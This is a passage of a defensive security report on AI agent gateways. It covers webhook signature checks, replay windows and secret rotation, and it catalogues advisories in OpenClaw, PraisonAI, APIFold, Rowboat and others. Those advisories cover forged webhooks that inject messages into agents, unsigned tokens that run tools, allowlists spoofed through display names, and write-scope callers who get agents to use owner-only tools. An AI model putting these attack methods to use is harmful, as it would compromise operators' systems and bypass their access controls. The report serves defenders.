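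The gateway has to check the signature before it checks for repeats. Otherwise a stranger could fill the store with invented identifiers, or use a real identifier before the genuine event arrived, causing the gateway to discard that event. The gateway must also look up and record each identifier in one atomic operation, or two copies that arrive together may both pass. The Go library *go webhook* does this atomically and fails closed, refusing the request if it can't consult the store.

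Parsing comes last because a parser is a lot of code to expose to unverified senders. According to a comment in Stripe's Ruby library, on some old versions of Ruby an attacker could have filled the server's memory with payloads that the server parsed before checking them. In an agent gateway, the same rule should keep unverified text out of the model's prompt.

### Where Stripe and GitHub depart from the standard

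Hookdeck's *Stripe webhooks* explains that Stripe, the payments company, signs the timestamp and the body. The event's identifier is inside the body, so a receiver has to parse the body before it can check for repeats, which is safe after verifying the signature. Setting the time tolerance to 0 in Stripe's libraries turns off the timestamp check, although an administrator might mistake it for the strictest setting.

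GitHub signs only the body of a webhook request. GitHub's *Best practices for using webhooks* recommends using the `X-GitHub-Delivery` header to defend against replays, but the signature doesn't cover that header. Someone who captures a request can therefore change its delivery identifier without invalidating the signature. Nous Research accepts this limit in Hermes, which relies on remembering GitHub's delivery identifiers for one hour.

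A receiver can do better by storing the signature itself, because the same body and key always produce the same signature. It would have to keep each 32-byte signature for as long as it uses the key. It could also query the provider's API about the event before acting, a technique ngrok refers to as calling back the service. For the company's code reviews, the proxy could check whether the proposed change is still open and whether the agent has already reviewed that version.

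Accepting several signature schemes on one route creates another vulnerability. Hermes used to accept a generic signature that covered only the body, and now rejects it. But GitHub's scheme computes the same value from the same body and key, so an attacker could relabel an old captured signature as GitHub's. Hermes therefore lets an administrator restrict each route to one scheme. Nous Research also advises changing the secret when a sender moves from the old format to a timestamped one, because only a new secret invalidates the captured signatures everywhere.

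### How long to remember an event

Most providers allow the timestamp to differ from the receiver's clock by one to ten minutes. Stripe's and Svix's libraries default to five minutes. A much narrower window would reject genuine requests when a proxy is slow or the two clocks are out of sync, and a wider one gives an attacker more time to replay a captured request.

Suppose a request has timestamp T and the gateway accepts timestamps within 300 seconds of its own clock. The request is valid from T − 300 to T + 300, a span of 600 seconds. An attacker can use the whole span only if the provider's clock runs 300 seconds ahead of the gateway's. If both clocks are accurate, the request expires 300 seconds after the provider sends it.

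The gateway should keep each request's identifier until its own clock reads T + 300, where T is the request's timestamp. If it deleted identifiers 300 seconds after they arrived, an attacker could replay a request from a sender with a fast clock while that request was still valid. In the worst case, the sender's clock is 300 seconds ahead and the gateway must keep the identifier for 600 seconds. At 20 events a second, the replay store would then hold 20 × 600 = 12,000 identifiers, or about 430 kilobytes if each takes 36 bytes.

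To catch genuine retries, the gateway must store identifiers for much longer. Suppose it starts a run but its reply to the provider gets lost. The provider treats the delivery as failed and tries again, perhaps hours later. Under Standard Webhooks the new attempt gets a new timestamp, since otherwise every late retry would fail the time check. Skovik's *Receiving webhooks*, from a service that follows the specification, confirms that the identifier stays the same across retries while the timestamp changes. The retry therefore passes the signature and timestamp checks, and the gateway can recognize it only by its identifier. If the gateway no longer has that identifier stored, the agent does the work twice.

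The receiver should therefore store identifiers for longer than the provider keeps retrying. With retries over three days, 20 events a second would produce 5,184,000 identifiers, or roughly 190 megabytes at the same size per identifier. An ordinary database can easily hold that much, and unlike an in-memory store, it survives a restart. Hermes keeps delivery identifiers for one hour. Either Hermes or OpenClaw could start a second run for a retry that arrives the next day, unless a proxy in front of it stores the identifiers for longer.

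If the gateway records an event's identifier and then crashes before it starts the run, it will mistake the retry for a duplicate and never handle the event. The store should distinguish events in progress from those the gateway has safely accepted, and let failed events through again. For a true duplicate, the receiver should return a success code, as Hermes does, because an error may prompt the provider to retry again.

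Administrators also need to check which identifier they store. Shopify's *Delivery structure* lists one identifier for each delivery and another shared by all deliveries from the same merchant action. A receiver that removes duplicates by the shared identifier could discard deliveries it needs.

### Choosing and replacing the secret

A six-digit secret has a million possible values, so an attacker making 100 guesses a second would find it within 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours. A secret of 32 random bytes has 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and trying them all at the same rate would take about 10⁷⁵ seconds.

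Rate limits give short secrets only limited protection. OpenClaw throttles a client after 20 failed attempts at the hook token in 60 seconds. At 20 guesses a minute per address, an attacker could need up to 35 days to guess a six-digit token from one address, but only up to 50 minutes from 1,000 addresses. Rate limits don't protect a signing secret from an attacker who has captured one signed request. That attacker can test guesses on their own computer without contacting the gateway, and a million HMAC calculations take seconds at most, so only a long random secret protects against this attack.

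The secret that signs webhooks should have no other use. Twilio, which sends webhooks about phone calls and text messages, signs them with the customer's account token by default (Twilio, *Webhooks security*). A leak from the webhook receiver therefore also exposes the account credential. Twilio now prefers that customers use separate signing keys in production. Svix's *Webhook secret* recommends a different secret for each endpoint, so that a leak at one does not affect the others.

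Svix's *Secret rotation* describes how Standard Webhooks lets a provider and receiver replace a shared secret without switching at the same moment. The signature header can hold several signatures, so during the changeover the provider signs each message with both the old secret and the new one. A receiver that knows either secret will find a match and can switch at any time before the provider stops using the old one. The *standardwebhooks 0.2.0* library checks at most 64 signatures in a header, so an attacker can't make it check an endless list.

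Some providers sign each webhook only once. FirstPromoter, which sends webhooks about referral sales, retries old deliveries with their original signatures even after the customer changes the key, so its customers may need to accept both the old and new keys for a while. Twilio's *Webhook shared keys* describes using a header to identify the signing key. The receiver should use that header only to choose among keys it already holds.

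An overlap suits a scheduled change but is dangerous after a theft, because the thief can use the old secret for as long as the receiver accepts it. After a known leak, the company should stop accepting the old secret at once, even if some genuine events fail until the provider has the new one. OpenClaw's configuration holds only one hook token, so changing it interrupts every sender still using the old one. With a verifying proxy, the proxy is the only sender that needs the new token.

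### How far providers' schemes differ

ngrok studied 100 webhook providers and built support for more than 50. It found that 65% used HMAC, 16% used no authentication, and 8% used a shared secret such as a bearer token. Among the HMAC providers, 83% used SHA-256, but only 31.9% signed a timestamp to limit replays, 27.7% marked the version of their scheme, and 8.5% allowed customers to change keys without an interruption.

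ngrok also reports that only 17% of the HMAC providers had none of these three extra controls. That can't be right. The three shares add up to about 68%, so at least 32% must have had none, even if no provider had more than one.

The study is also several years old. Casey (2023) had presented ngrok's collection of more than 100 implementations by July 2023, five months before Standard Webhooks 1.0.0 was released. ngrok sells webhook verification and chose which providers to support by customer demand, so the percentages may not hold for webhooks in general, but they are still a good reason to check what each provider signs before relying on the signature.

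The differences matter because code written for one provider rarely works for another. Among the providers ngrok integrated that had at least one extra control, only Calendly and Mux used the same procedure. About 10% of the providers it integrated left essential details out of their documentation, such as how they encoded the signature. ngrok's engineers worked these out by trial and error, and they suspect many developers would give up and skip verification.

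Standard Webhooks has not removed these differences. Palo Alto Networks' *Signed Webhook Deliveries* uses GitHub's header name but puts `v1=` before the signature, where GitHub puts `sha256=`. Ripple's *Verifying webhooks* gives the time in milliseconds, so a receiver that expects seconds would date every request tens of thousands of years in the future and reject it. AhaSend, an email service, follows the specification's headers and signed string but uses the secret's literal text as the key, while the standard libraries decode the secret first.

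These mismatches usually make a receiver reject genuine requests, which is safe unless a developer who can't find the cause turns off the timestamp or signature check to get the webhook working. Using the provider's own library avoids most of these mismatches. For developers who write the check themselves, GitHub publishes a sample secret and payload with the expected signature, so they can find mistakes in the calculation before connecting the webhook to an agent.

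## How webhook and sender checks fail in agent software

PraisonAI connects its agents to WhatsApp and the project tracker Linear through separate adapters. Both adapters had a correct signature check, which computed an HMAC with SHA-256 and compared the result in constant time. However, according to GitLab's *GHSA-x92v-rpx6-p6cw* (2026), they ran the check only if the administrator had configured a secret. A fresh installation has none, so both adapters accepted forged events by default.

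### When a missing secret turns the check off

The adapters failed open, accepting requests when they couldn't carry out the security check. Anyone who could reach the WhatsApp endpoint could forge a message from any sender, and the agent would treat it as real. If that sender could have the agent run commands, the attacker could too. A forged Linear event could make the agent act on an issue that no genuine event had mentioned. GitLab's *GHSA-fc26-m9pf-v56q* (2026) adds that the Linear bot then tried to post the agent's answer with its own token, so anyone reading the issue would have seen an ordinary comment from the bot.

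Users are unlikely to notice this flaw because genuine events still work. For example, the company's administrator might move the gateway to a new server and forget to copy the code-hosting service's secret. Code reviews would stop if the gateway failed closed, and the developer would soon ask why. If it failed open, reviews would continue, but strangers could request them too. Failing closed is riskier for the monitoring webhook, since nobody may notice that outage reports are being rejected until the website is down. A scheduled test event would reveal the problem earlier.

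PraisonAI's Linear adapter logged a warning at startup, but an administrator can learn more by sending an unsigned request. The second Linear report describes such a test. With no secret configured, an unsigned event returned status 200 and started the agent. With a secret configured, events with missing or wrong signatures returned 401 and never reached the agent, while a correctly signed event returned 200 and reached it. The test needs the correctly signed event because a broken endpoint that rejected every request would also reject the forgeries.

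Making the adapters run the signature check every time would not have been enough, because a missing secret defaulted to an empty string and anyone can compute an HMAC with an empty key. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3523* therefore suggests refusing every request with status 403 if no secret is set, before checking the signature. PraisonAI fixed both adapters in version 4.6.59.

OpenClaw's adapter for Telnyx, a telephone service, had the same problem. Telnyx signs events with Ed25519, a public-key scheme, so the receiver needs Telnyx's public key to verify them. GCVE's *GHSA-4HG8-92X6-H2F3* (2026) records that OpenClaw versions up to 2026.2.13 could accept unsigned events if the administrator had not supplied that key. The flaw affected only installations that had enabled the optional voice-call plugin and exposed its webhook. OpenClaw now requires the key unless a developer turns verification off,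 which triggers a prominent warning at startup.

If a secret is missing, software can refuse to start, as Hermes does, or start and reject each request, as the suggested PraisonAI repair would. Refusing to start makes the mistake obvious, but it can also take every other channel offline. Rejecting requests keeps the other channels running, but the administrator has to notice the errors. For an agent that can run shell commands, either is much safer than only logging a warning.

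### Endpoints that never check a signature

APIFold turns the description of a web service's interface into an MCP server that agents can use. It had code for checking webhook signatures, but no request ever reached it. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47769* (2026), the function that created the server's webhook routes could take a set of validators, one for each kind of event, but the server called it without any. With no validator for an incoming request, the code skipped the check.

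Configuring a secret would not have helped, because APIFold skipped the check regardless of the configuration. Anyone who knew a server's short name could send it invented events, which APIFold stored in its databases and later served to agents as trusted information. A forged event could therefore affect an agent long after the attacker had disconnected. If a company's monitoring data passed through such a server, an agent might investigate an outage that never happened or act on a false report that a repair had succeeded.

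A unit test of the signature function would have passed, and so would a test that handed a validator directly to the request handler, because the fault lay in how the server connected the validator to the handler. To catch it, a tester has to send the unsigned request to the running server's real address and check both the status code and the database. APIFold's developers have patched the flaw, but the patch does not remove forged events already in the database. An administrator who ran an earlier version should also review the stored events.

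PraisonAI's AgentMail adapter, which lets an agent receive email, did not check signatures in webhook mode. VulnCheck's *PraisonAI AgentMail before 4.6.78 Message Injection via Webhook* describes how an attacker could submit a forged email with any sender address. The attacker could also bypass the adapter's lists of allowed and blocked senders, because the lists compared addresses correctly but relied on the sender address the attacker had supplied.

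With AgentMail, the attacker could also ask the agent a question and have it send whatever it was able to look up to an address the attacker controls. An attacker who forges a Linear event may never see the answer, because the bot posts it inside the company's project. A reply in the outgoing mail with no matching incoming message at the mail service would be a sign of the AgentMail attack.

The fix is to verify the signature before checking the sender lists. The mail events carry signatures in Svix's format, so PraisonAI could have used an existing library. Version 4.6.78 fixed the flaw, so an administrator who upgraded only to 4.6.59 for the WhatsApp and Linear fixes would still be exposed. NVD's *CVE-2026-61436* appears to describe the same missing check under a second number, and the Linear flaw also has two advisories, so there can be more advisories than separate flaws.

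### Letting the caller choose the check

Rowboat, another agent product, included an experimental webhook component that ran tools for callers with a JSON Web Token. Such a token contains a header, a set of claims about the caller and normally a signature. The header names the algorithm for checking the signature, and the standard includes the value "none" for unsigned tokens. According to *Rowboat Labs Rowboat 0.1.67 Authentication Bypass Issues* (davidgilmore, 2026), Rowboat followed whatever the header specified.

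A caller could therefore present an unsigned token, claim to be any user or service, and run tools under that identity. This gave an attacker more direct control than a forged chat message would, because the attacker could call a tool without first persuading a model to do so. If the logs recorded the claimed identity, they would also be misleading, showing a known user making an apparently normal request.

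The receiver should use an algorithm fixed in advance and reject tokens that specify any other. To test for the flaw, a developer can send an unsigned token to a test copy of the agent and confirm that no tool runs.

OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-6635* (2026) lists no fix for the flaw, which affects Rowboat versions up to 0.1.67, and reports that the developers did not respond to the disclosure. The technical account comes from the person who reported the flaw, and the developers have not confirmed it. Because the component is experimental, an administrator can easily leave it off, or at least keep its port unreachable from other machines.

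A similar mistake can occur after a signature has passed. OpenClaw's Twilio adapter used an identifier from an unsigned header to recognize repeated events. GitLab's *GHSA-gcj7-r3hg-m7w6* (2026) explains that someone who captured a request could replay it by changing only that header. GitHub's unsigned delivery identifier creates the same weakness. OpenClaw now ties the replay check to the authenticated part of the request. Developers can test any adapter by sending a signed event twice, changing every unsigned header the second time, and confirming that the agent acts only once.

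### Development exceptions that remain on

Developers often test webhooks on a laptop that the provider can't reach directly. They use a tunnel, a service such as ngrok that gives the laptop a temporary public address and forwards requests to it. Twilio's signatures depend on the public address to which Twilio sent the request, but the program on the laptop sees a local address, so it can reject a genuine signature.

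OpenClaw's voice-call plugin had an option to support a tunneling service's free tier. OSV's *GHSA-c37p-4qqg-3p76* (2026) records that, with the option on, the plugin accepted requests without a valid Twilio signature. The option's name referred to loopback, but internet requests forwarded through a tunnel or a reverse proxy on the host also arrive over loopback. An outsider who found the tunnel's address could send forged call events or flood the endpoint.

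The plugin and the option were both off by default, so the flaw affected only people who had turned on both and exposed the webhook. Suwansathit and colleagues write more broadly that exceptions like this one effectively disabled verification in production, but they do not count the affected installations. They explain well how the exception survived: OpenClaw's documentation called it "less secure", which suggests reduced protection, when the exception removed the signature check entirely.

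OpenClaw kept the option but changed it in version 2026.2.14 so that it lets the plugin read the headers the tunnel adds, reconstruct the public address and then check the signature properly. This is a better fix than removing the option, because developers who still needed the tunnel might have turned off verification altogether.

Reading those headers is also risky. Corgea's *OpenClaw optional voice-call plugin* describes an earlier flaw, fixed in version 2026.2.3, in which callers behind certain proxies could use forwarded headers to get past verification. As with a reverse proxy, the defense is to accept such headers only from a source the administrator has listed as trusted. A gateway with a fixed public address can avoid the issue by storing that address in its configuration.

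An administrator can look for these exceptions by searching the configuration for words like "skip", "bypass" and "insecure". The unsigned test request should come from outside the network, through the same tunnel or proxy that real events use. A test from the gateway's own machine may trigger an exception that doesn't apply to outside callers, or miss one that applies only to forwarded requests.

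### Genuine events that name the wrong person

A gateway can trust the wrong person even when an event is correctly signed. Nextcloud Talk, a self-hosted chat service, sends each sender's permanent account identifier along with a display name that the user can change. OpenClaw's plugin for the service compared both with the administrator's allowlist and let the message through if either matched.

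Suppose an administrator adds `alice` to the allowlist, meaning the account with that identifier. Any other user of the same Nextcloud server could change their display name to `alice` and give the agent instructions. Verifying the webhook would not prevent this, because the message came from Nextcloud and contained the sender's actual display name. At the company, removing the contractor from the allowlist would not keep them out if they could change their display name to match the developer's entry.

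OSV's *GHSA-r5h9-vjqc-hq3r* (2026) rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10. It affected only people who had installed the separate Nextcloud Talk plugin, and OpenClaw fixed it in version 2026.2.6.

Telegram gives each account a permanent number and lets its owner choose a username, which someone else can claim if the owner gives it up. OpenClaw used to accept either the number or the username in an allowlist. If a trusted contact released the name `@alice`, whoever registered it next would get that contact's access to the agent. This attack is harder than the one on Nextcloud Talk because the attacker must wait for a listed name to become available. OSV's *GHSA-mj5r-hh7j-4gxf* (2026) gives it a score of 6.9 on the same scale.

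In both cases OpenClaw's developers had deliberately accepted names because they are easier to type than account numbers. Suwansathit and colleagues found that the project's tests checked that name matching worked. One Telegram test passed only if a message from a listed username reached the agent, and the developers fixed the flaw by keeping the test but reversing its expected result.

Checking the permanent identifier first and falling back on the name would still have let an attacker in, because the attacker's identifier would fail but their chosen name would pass. OpenClaw therefore removed the name comparison from both adapters. In the Nextcloud Talk plugin, the function that checks the allowlist no longer receives the display name, which makes it harder for a later developer to restore the mistake by accident.

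Existing Telegram configurations also needed repair, because an allowlist of usernames would no longer match anyone. OpenClaw extended its repair command, `openclaw doctor --fix`, to look up the numeric ID behind each username and write it into the configuration. The lookup returns only the current holder of a username, so if the name has already changed hands, the command may give the new holder permanent access. An administrator should confirm each ID with the person concerned, preferably over another channel.

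OpenClaw made matching by identifier the default for its chat allowlists more generally on February 24, 2026, according to a change attached to its *Security Policy* (2026). An administrator can restore name matching with `dangerouslyAllowNameMatching`, a setting intended for emergencies. The `openclaw security audit` command warns about entries that rely on changeable names, email addresses or tags in several channels, including Slack, Discord and Microsoft Teams.

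In March, after the February change, OSV's *GHSA-f5mf-3r52-r83w* (2026) reported that the adapter for personal accounts on Zalo, a Vietnamese chat service, still matched groups by name. An attacker could get another group accepted by giving it the name of an approved group, if the sender rules were also permissive. OpenClaw's *fix(routing): require ids for slack and msteams allowlists* made a similar correction for channel and team names. A rule about identifying people also has to cover groups, channels and teams, because an allowlist may grant access through any of them.

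Automatically converting names to identifiers does not fully solve the problem either. OpenClaw's Slack adapter resolves allowlist entries at startup if it has the necessary access, so an entry that contains a name may refer to a different account after a restart. OSV's *GHSA-c29c-2q9c-pc86* describes a later Slack flaw, fixed in version 2026.5.3, that could give one person agent access intended for another. It recommended listing stable user identifiers until the upgrade.

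Discord allowlists had a related problem that did not require anyone to take over a name. OpenClaw simplified names before comparing them, and GitLab's *GHSA-4cqv-h74h-93j4* (2026) reports that two different names could be simplified to the same text. The gateway would then match names that looked different to an administrator.

Email senders are harder to verify because the sender writes the From address. A valid signature from a mail service shows that the service reported the message, but someone may still have forged the address. The administrator needs to know whether the mail service verifies the sending domain and passes the result to the gateway. An email address alone is a poor basis for permission to use an agent with a shell.

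A permanent identifier ensures that permission stays with the account the administrator approved. It does not prove that the right person is using that account, and it remains valid after someone leaves the company. The gateway must also verify the event before it reads the identifier, because otherwise a forger can insert the correct identifier.

### Whether separate adapters explain the pattern

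Suwansathit and colleagues sorted 35 advisories about OpenClaw's channels into three groups. Thirteen involved ways around an allowlist, ten failures to authenticate webhooks, and twelve disclosed information or injected content. The last group includes cases where the Telegram adapter wrote its bot token to a debug log and the Slack adapter passed unfiltered event text to the agent.

These 35 advisories come from the February snapshot of 190. The full April collection has 119 channel advisories, and the paper does not divide the other 84 in the same way. It attributes all 119 to one recurring cause, the use of changeable identity fields in access rules, but by its own count that cause accounts for only 13 of the 35 February advisories (37%).

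According to the paper, the mistakes recur because developers wrote each adapter separately. The Nextcloud Talk and Telegram cases support this, since their code used different fields from different services but reached the same wrong decision. PraisonAI provides some outside support, since two of its adapters skipped verification when no secret was set and a third had no verification at all.

But separate development can't be the whole explanation. OpenClaw's developers wanted name matching and tested it as a feature. If they had put it in shared code, every channel that used that code would have had the flaw. The Twilio exception was also a deliberate, documented option. Telnyx was part of the same voice-call plugin but skipped verification for a different reason, a missing key. The paper does not compare OpenClaw with a similar product that had shared checks from the start, so it can't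 separate the effect of scattered code from that of haste or a preference for convenience.

The proposed remedy is still a good one. Each adapter would have to provide a function that verifies webhooks, and all these functions would have to pass the same tests. A separate function, shared by all adapters, would select the permanent identifier for the allowlist. Suwansathit and colleagues argue that the tests would have exposed the Telnyx and Twilio flaws before release, and that the shared function would have prevented all 13 allowlist flaws. The first claim holds only if the tests cover a missing key and a request forwarded through a tunnel, and the second only if the shared function rejects display names.

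Together the two functions could address at most 23 of the 35 advisories. The paper also proposes common rules for how adapters handle credentials, which might have prevented some of the remaining 12, such as the one about the token in Telegram's log.

APIFold shows why the shared check must be compulsory. Its route-building code could take validators, but the server started without them. A safer gateway would not create a webhook route without a verifier. Its function for starting a run would also accept only events that a verifier had approved, so forgetting the check would cause an error instead of leaving the endpoint open.

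The adapters can share these rules without using the same calculation. Suwansathit and colleagues summarize OpenClaw's repairs as applying HMAC-SHA256 everywhere, but Telnyx's Ed25519 signatures need different code. OpenClaw's developers have moved partway toward the proposal, since the Telnyx repair included a central verification helper and stronger tests. A mistake in central code can affect every adapter, but reviewers and developers only need to check and fix the code in one place.

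The verifying proxy in front of the company's gateway can provide some of this protection now. It can refuse any route without a configured secret and check each provider's signature, even if an adapter behind it fails open. This works only if outside callers can't reach the adapter directly. The proxy can't correct an allowlist that matches display names, so the administrator still has to replace those entries with permanent identifiers. The administrator also has to try changing a test account's display name to one on the list.

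## How an authenticated caller gains authority it was not given

After the gateway verifies a sender and matches the message to the right account, it still has to limit that sender to the permissions the administrator granted. Suppose the company puts a screen on the office wall to show what its agents are doing, and gives the screen a credential with only read scope. Anyone who copies that credential should be able to read the gateway's status and logs but change nothing. In the first half of 2026, researchers found a series of OpenClaw flaws that let callers exceed limits like this one. The flaws work in five ways, and some use two of those ways together.

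### Scopes that the caller chooses

An OpenClaw client can safely ask for scopes when it connects, as long as the gateway checks the request against what someone approved during pairing.

In versions 2026.2.22 to 2026.2.24, a caller could avoid the comparison. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw unpaired device identity can bypass operator pairing and self-assign operator scopes* (2026), the caller needed only the gateway's shared secret and a device identity that it had created and signed itself. The signature proved only that the caller held a key it had made. The gateway accepted the secret and granted whatever scopes the caller requested, including `operator.admin`, without checking whether anyone had paired the device. Version 2026.2.25 added that check but kept some existing exceptions for the Control UI, the web page for managing the gateway.

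Ten days after publishing that advisory, GitHub published a closely related one for CVE-2026-22172, in which the caller presented no device. *OpenClaw* (2026) describes how certain backend programs that connected with the shared secret kept any scopes they declared, because the gateway had no device record to compare them with. The earlier repair did not help, because a rule that devices must be paired does not apply when the caller presents no device. Since version 2026.3.12, the gateway removes scopes from these connections if it can't tie them to anything on its own side.

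The Control UI had the same problem when people reached it through a trusted proxy, which checks their login for the gateway. GitHub's *OpenClaw's Trusted-proxy Control UI sessions retain privileged scopes without device identity* (2026) records a fix in version 2026.3.22. OffSeq's *OpenClaw* summarizes a July advisory about another trusted-proxy flaw, fixed in 2026.5.18, in which the gateway accepted the declared scopes before checking them against an approval. OpenClaw's developers therefore fixed the same mistake in four releases, one kind of connection at a time. The gateway would have avoided all four flaws if it had started every connection with no scopes and added only those in its own records.

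### A stronger identity inside the gateway

Parts of a gateway often call one another. For example, a plugin that receives an event may need to start an agent, and the method that starts agents requires a caller with scopes. A developer can pass along the event sender's identity or create an internal caller that always has enough authority. The second option is easier and never causes a permission error, so the developer may not notice that anything is wrong.

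GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-32916, describes the second option. In versions from 2026.3.7 up to, but not including, 2026.3.11, the component that let plugins start agents and manage sessions called the gateway's methods as a synthetic operator, an internal client that corresponded to no real person and always had administrator scopes. The methods still checked scopes, but they checked the synthetic operator's, so the check always passed.

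Some plugin routes skip the gateway's login so that each plugin can verify its own webhooks. A stranger with no credential could send a request to such a route and, depending on the plugin, make the gateway delete sessions, read their contents or start an agent. A plugin that rejected unverified events before doing anything else should have kept strangers out. Even then, a genuine webhook sender's requests would have carried an administrator's authority. With OpenClaw's fix, the resulting calls keep the real caller's authorization.

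Plugin routes behind the gateway's own login had a similar flaw, CVE-2026-35669. According to GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), the gateway ran the plugin's code with scopes that included `operator.admin`, even though the logged-in caller held only a limited set. If the company had moved its build-results plugin behind that login, the wall screen's read-only credential could have opened the page, and the plugin would have handled the request as an administrator. The caller could still do only what the plugin's code offered. Version 2026.3.25 stopped adding the administrator scope and was meant to preserve the caller's own limits.

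GitHub's *OpenClaw* (2026), the advisory for CVE-2026-42429, describes a case in which OpenClaw did not preserve a caller's scopes. It concerns requests that arrive through a trusted proxy, which names the user and the scopes the request should have. A request that declared only read scope could reach a plugin with write scope, so a caller limited to reading could have gained the ability to act. Version 2026.4.8 fixed this.

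Two other reports from the same period describe what earlier repairs had missed. GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) lists a session-deletion fallback that still used a synthetic administrator in late March. GitHub's advisory *OpenClaw* found that version 2026.3.28 still gave write scope to plugin routes without a gateway login. Over about a month, the developers reduced the automatic grant from administrator to write scope and then, on the routes in CVE-2026-42429, to the scope the caller actually had.

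### A second route to a protected action

In OpenClaw, a caller with only write scope who tries to change the configuration directly with `config.patch` gets the error "missing scope: operator.admin". But the chat command `/allowlist` also changes the configuration, which holds the gateway's list of people who may message the agent. In CVE-2026-35621, the same caller could use `/allowlist` to make a change they could not make through `config.patch`.

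GitHub's *OpenClaw*, the advisory for this flaw, traces the request through the code. The caller sends the `/allowlist` command through `chat.send`, which correctly accepts callers with write scope. The gateway builds an internal message, attaches the caller's scopes, and normally marks the sender as someone who may use chat commands. The code for `/allowlist` checks that mark but not the scopes. It then edits a copy of the configuration, confirms the result is valid, and writes it to disk.

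The caller's scopes were still attached to the message at the point of the write, so the gateway could have checked them and refused. The developers had already added an administrator check to `/config` and `/plugins`, which write to the same configuration, but not to `/allowlist`. If someone used a stolen token to add their own chat account to the list, revoking the token would not remove that account.

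The advisory's remedy is to require administrator scope before the command edits or saves anything. OpenClaw has other controls over which parts of the configuration chat commands may change, but the advisory warns against relying on them instead. Those controls do not check whether the caller is authorized to make the change. OpenClaw released the fix in version 2026.3.24.

GitHub's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) describes an earlier flaw in which a client that could send chat messages, but had no permission to approve shell commands, could approve them by sending `/approve` as a chat message. GitLab's *OpenClaw authorization bypass* (2026) explains that the direct approval method checked for the right scope, but the chat command called that method through a privileged internal client. One caller could therefore both request and approve a command, which separate scopes are meant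 to prevent.

GitHub's *OpenClaw's mutating internal ACP chat commands missed operator.admin scope enforcement* (2026) records the same omission in a group of commands for the Agent Client Protocol (ACP), which connects OpenClaw to other agents. The developers added the missing check in version 2026.3.22, two releases before they fixed the `/allowlist` flaw.

The problem returned after checks were added to each command. An OpenClaw session can inherit an external delivery route, which sends replies to a chat service such as Telegram. According to the security company Miggo, when a caller with write scope used `chat.send` to deliver a command into such a session, the gateway could treat the command as if it had come from the external chat service, even though the message still carried the caller's lower scopes. Commands that should have required approval or administrator scope, including changes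 to the configuration, plugins, MCP settings and allowlists, then ran with write scope alone.

GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026), a second report of the `/allowlist` flaw, recommended a scope check designed for internal channels. Such a check wouldn't apply to a message the gateway had classified as external, which probably explains how commands that already had a check became vulnerable again. OpenClaw fixed the problem in version 2026.5.18. Until they upgraded, administrators had to avoid giving write tokens to clients that could reach sessions with external routes, unless they trusted those clients as administrators.

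People who followed only one source could have learned of this flaw late. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-44898* (2026) lists it as CVE-2026-35674, published on May 29, while GitLab's *OpenClaw* (2026) dates the GitHub advisory July 2. The fixed version was available before either date, so administrators who installed updates promptly were protected even if they hadn't heard of the flaw.

### Asking the agent to use a forbidden tool

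OpenClaw reserves some tools for the gateway's owner, including `gateway`, which lets an agent manage the gateway itself, and `cron`, which schedules jobs. According to Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-25125* (2026), CVE-2026-32051 let callers with write scope use the owner's tools in versions up to 2026.2.26. These callers couldn't claim the owner's authority, but they could start an agent that had the tools.

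This is another confused deputy problem. The agent had permission to use the tool and the caller had permission to message the agent, but nothing checked whether the caller had permission to use the tool. If the company gave a temporary employee write access for a week, the employee could have asked the agent to schedule a job that kept running after the week ended. Version 2026.3.1 enforces the owner-only rule during agent runs and corrects how OpenClaw classifies the scopes that tools require.

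With the `/allowlist` flaw, the same command always took the same path through the code. Here a model decides whether to call the tool, so one attempt may fail and the next succeed. If an administrator asks the agent to change the schedule and it refuses, the administrator still doesn't know whether the gateway would have blocked the call.

Checking the caller also doesn't help if the owner starts the run and text the agent reads causes the model to misuse the tool. OpenClaw therefore limits which settings an agent can change, even on the owner's behalf. GitHub's *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (2026) reports that this limit relied on a hand-maintained list of forbidden settings. The list fell behind as developers added new settings, so an agent could change some that affected command execution and network security. Version 2026.4.23 replaced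 it with a short list of settings that agents may change, so the gateway now refuses changes to new settings by default.

### The right method on someone else's object

A caller may be allowed to use a method, but not on every object the method can reach. In CVE-2026-35660, the object was a stored conversation. VulnCheck's *OpenClaw < 2026.3.23* (2026) describes callers with write scope who sent an agent `/reset` or `/new` with another session's key. The gateway reset that session, even if it belonged to an administrator.

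GitHub's *OpenClaw Gateway `operator.write` can reach admin-only session reset via `chat.send` `/reset`* describes a related flaw in which a reset made the gateway archive the earlier transcript and restart the conversation under a new identifier. An attacker could thus make the administrator's agent lose track of a half-finished repair, although the old history would remain in the archive.

The gateway could have checked whether the caller may reset sessions at all, or whether this session belongs to the caller. OpenClaw now makes only the first check, by requiring administrator scope for a reset. An administrator can still reset everyone's sessions, which is not a flaw under OpenClaw's trust model.

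That solution would not work for a service with many separate customers, because each customer needs to manage their own objects. AutoGPT, a platform for building and running agents, had a flaw of this kind (CVE-2026-56823) in an endpoint that sends a test message, or ping, to a webhook created by a user. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-52857* (2026) explains that the endpoint looked up the webhook by its identifier without checking that it belonged to the user making the request. Someone with another user's webhook identifier could confirm that the webhook existed, learn which type of login provider it used, and sometimes send a ping on the other user's behalf.

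A scope check cannot catch this, because every AutoGPT user is allowed to ping webhooks. NVD's *CVE-2026-56823* (2026), the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the weakness as authorization bypass through a user-controlled key. The usual fix is to look up the webhook by both its identifier and the caller's account, so that other people's webhooks appear not to exist. Long random identifiers would make guessing harder, but they can leak through logs and shared links. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-56823* (2026) lists AutoGPT 0.6.64 as the fixed version and had no record of attacks as of November 8.

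### How far the pattern extends beyond OpenClaw

LiteLLM, the proxy that holds keys for AI model providers, is a useful test because its developers had no part in OpenClaw's design. Its roles include an administrator role, `proxy_admin`, and a read-only role. OSV's *LiteLLM* (2026) explains that in CVE-2026-35029 the endpoint for changing the proxy's configuration checked that callers had logged in but not that they were administrators. Any authenticated user could rewrite the configuration to read files on the server, take over privileged accounts and run code. Since version 1.83.0, the endpoint has required the administrator role.

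Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* confirmed the mechanism on a real installation of LiteLLM 1.74.0, where a read-only account changed the configuration and then gained full control. It also reports that version 1.81.0 refused the configuration change, but OSV lists every version before 1.83.0 as affected. Upgrading to 1.83.0 or later avoids the discrepancy.

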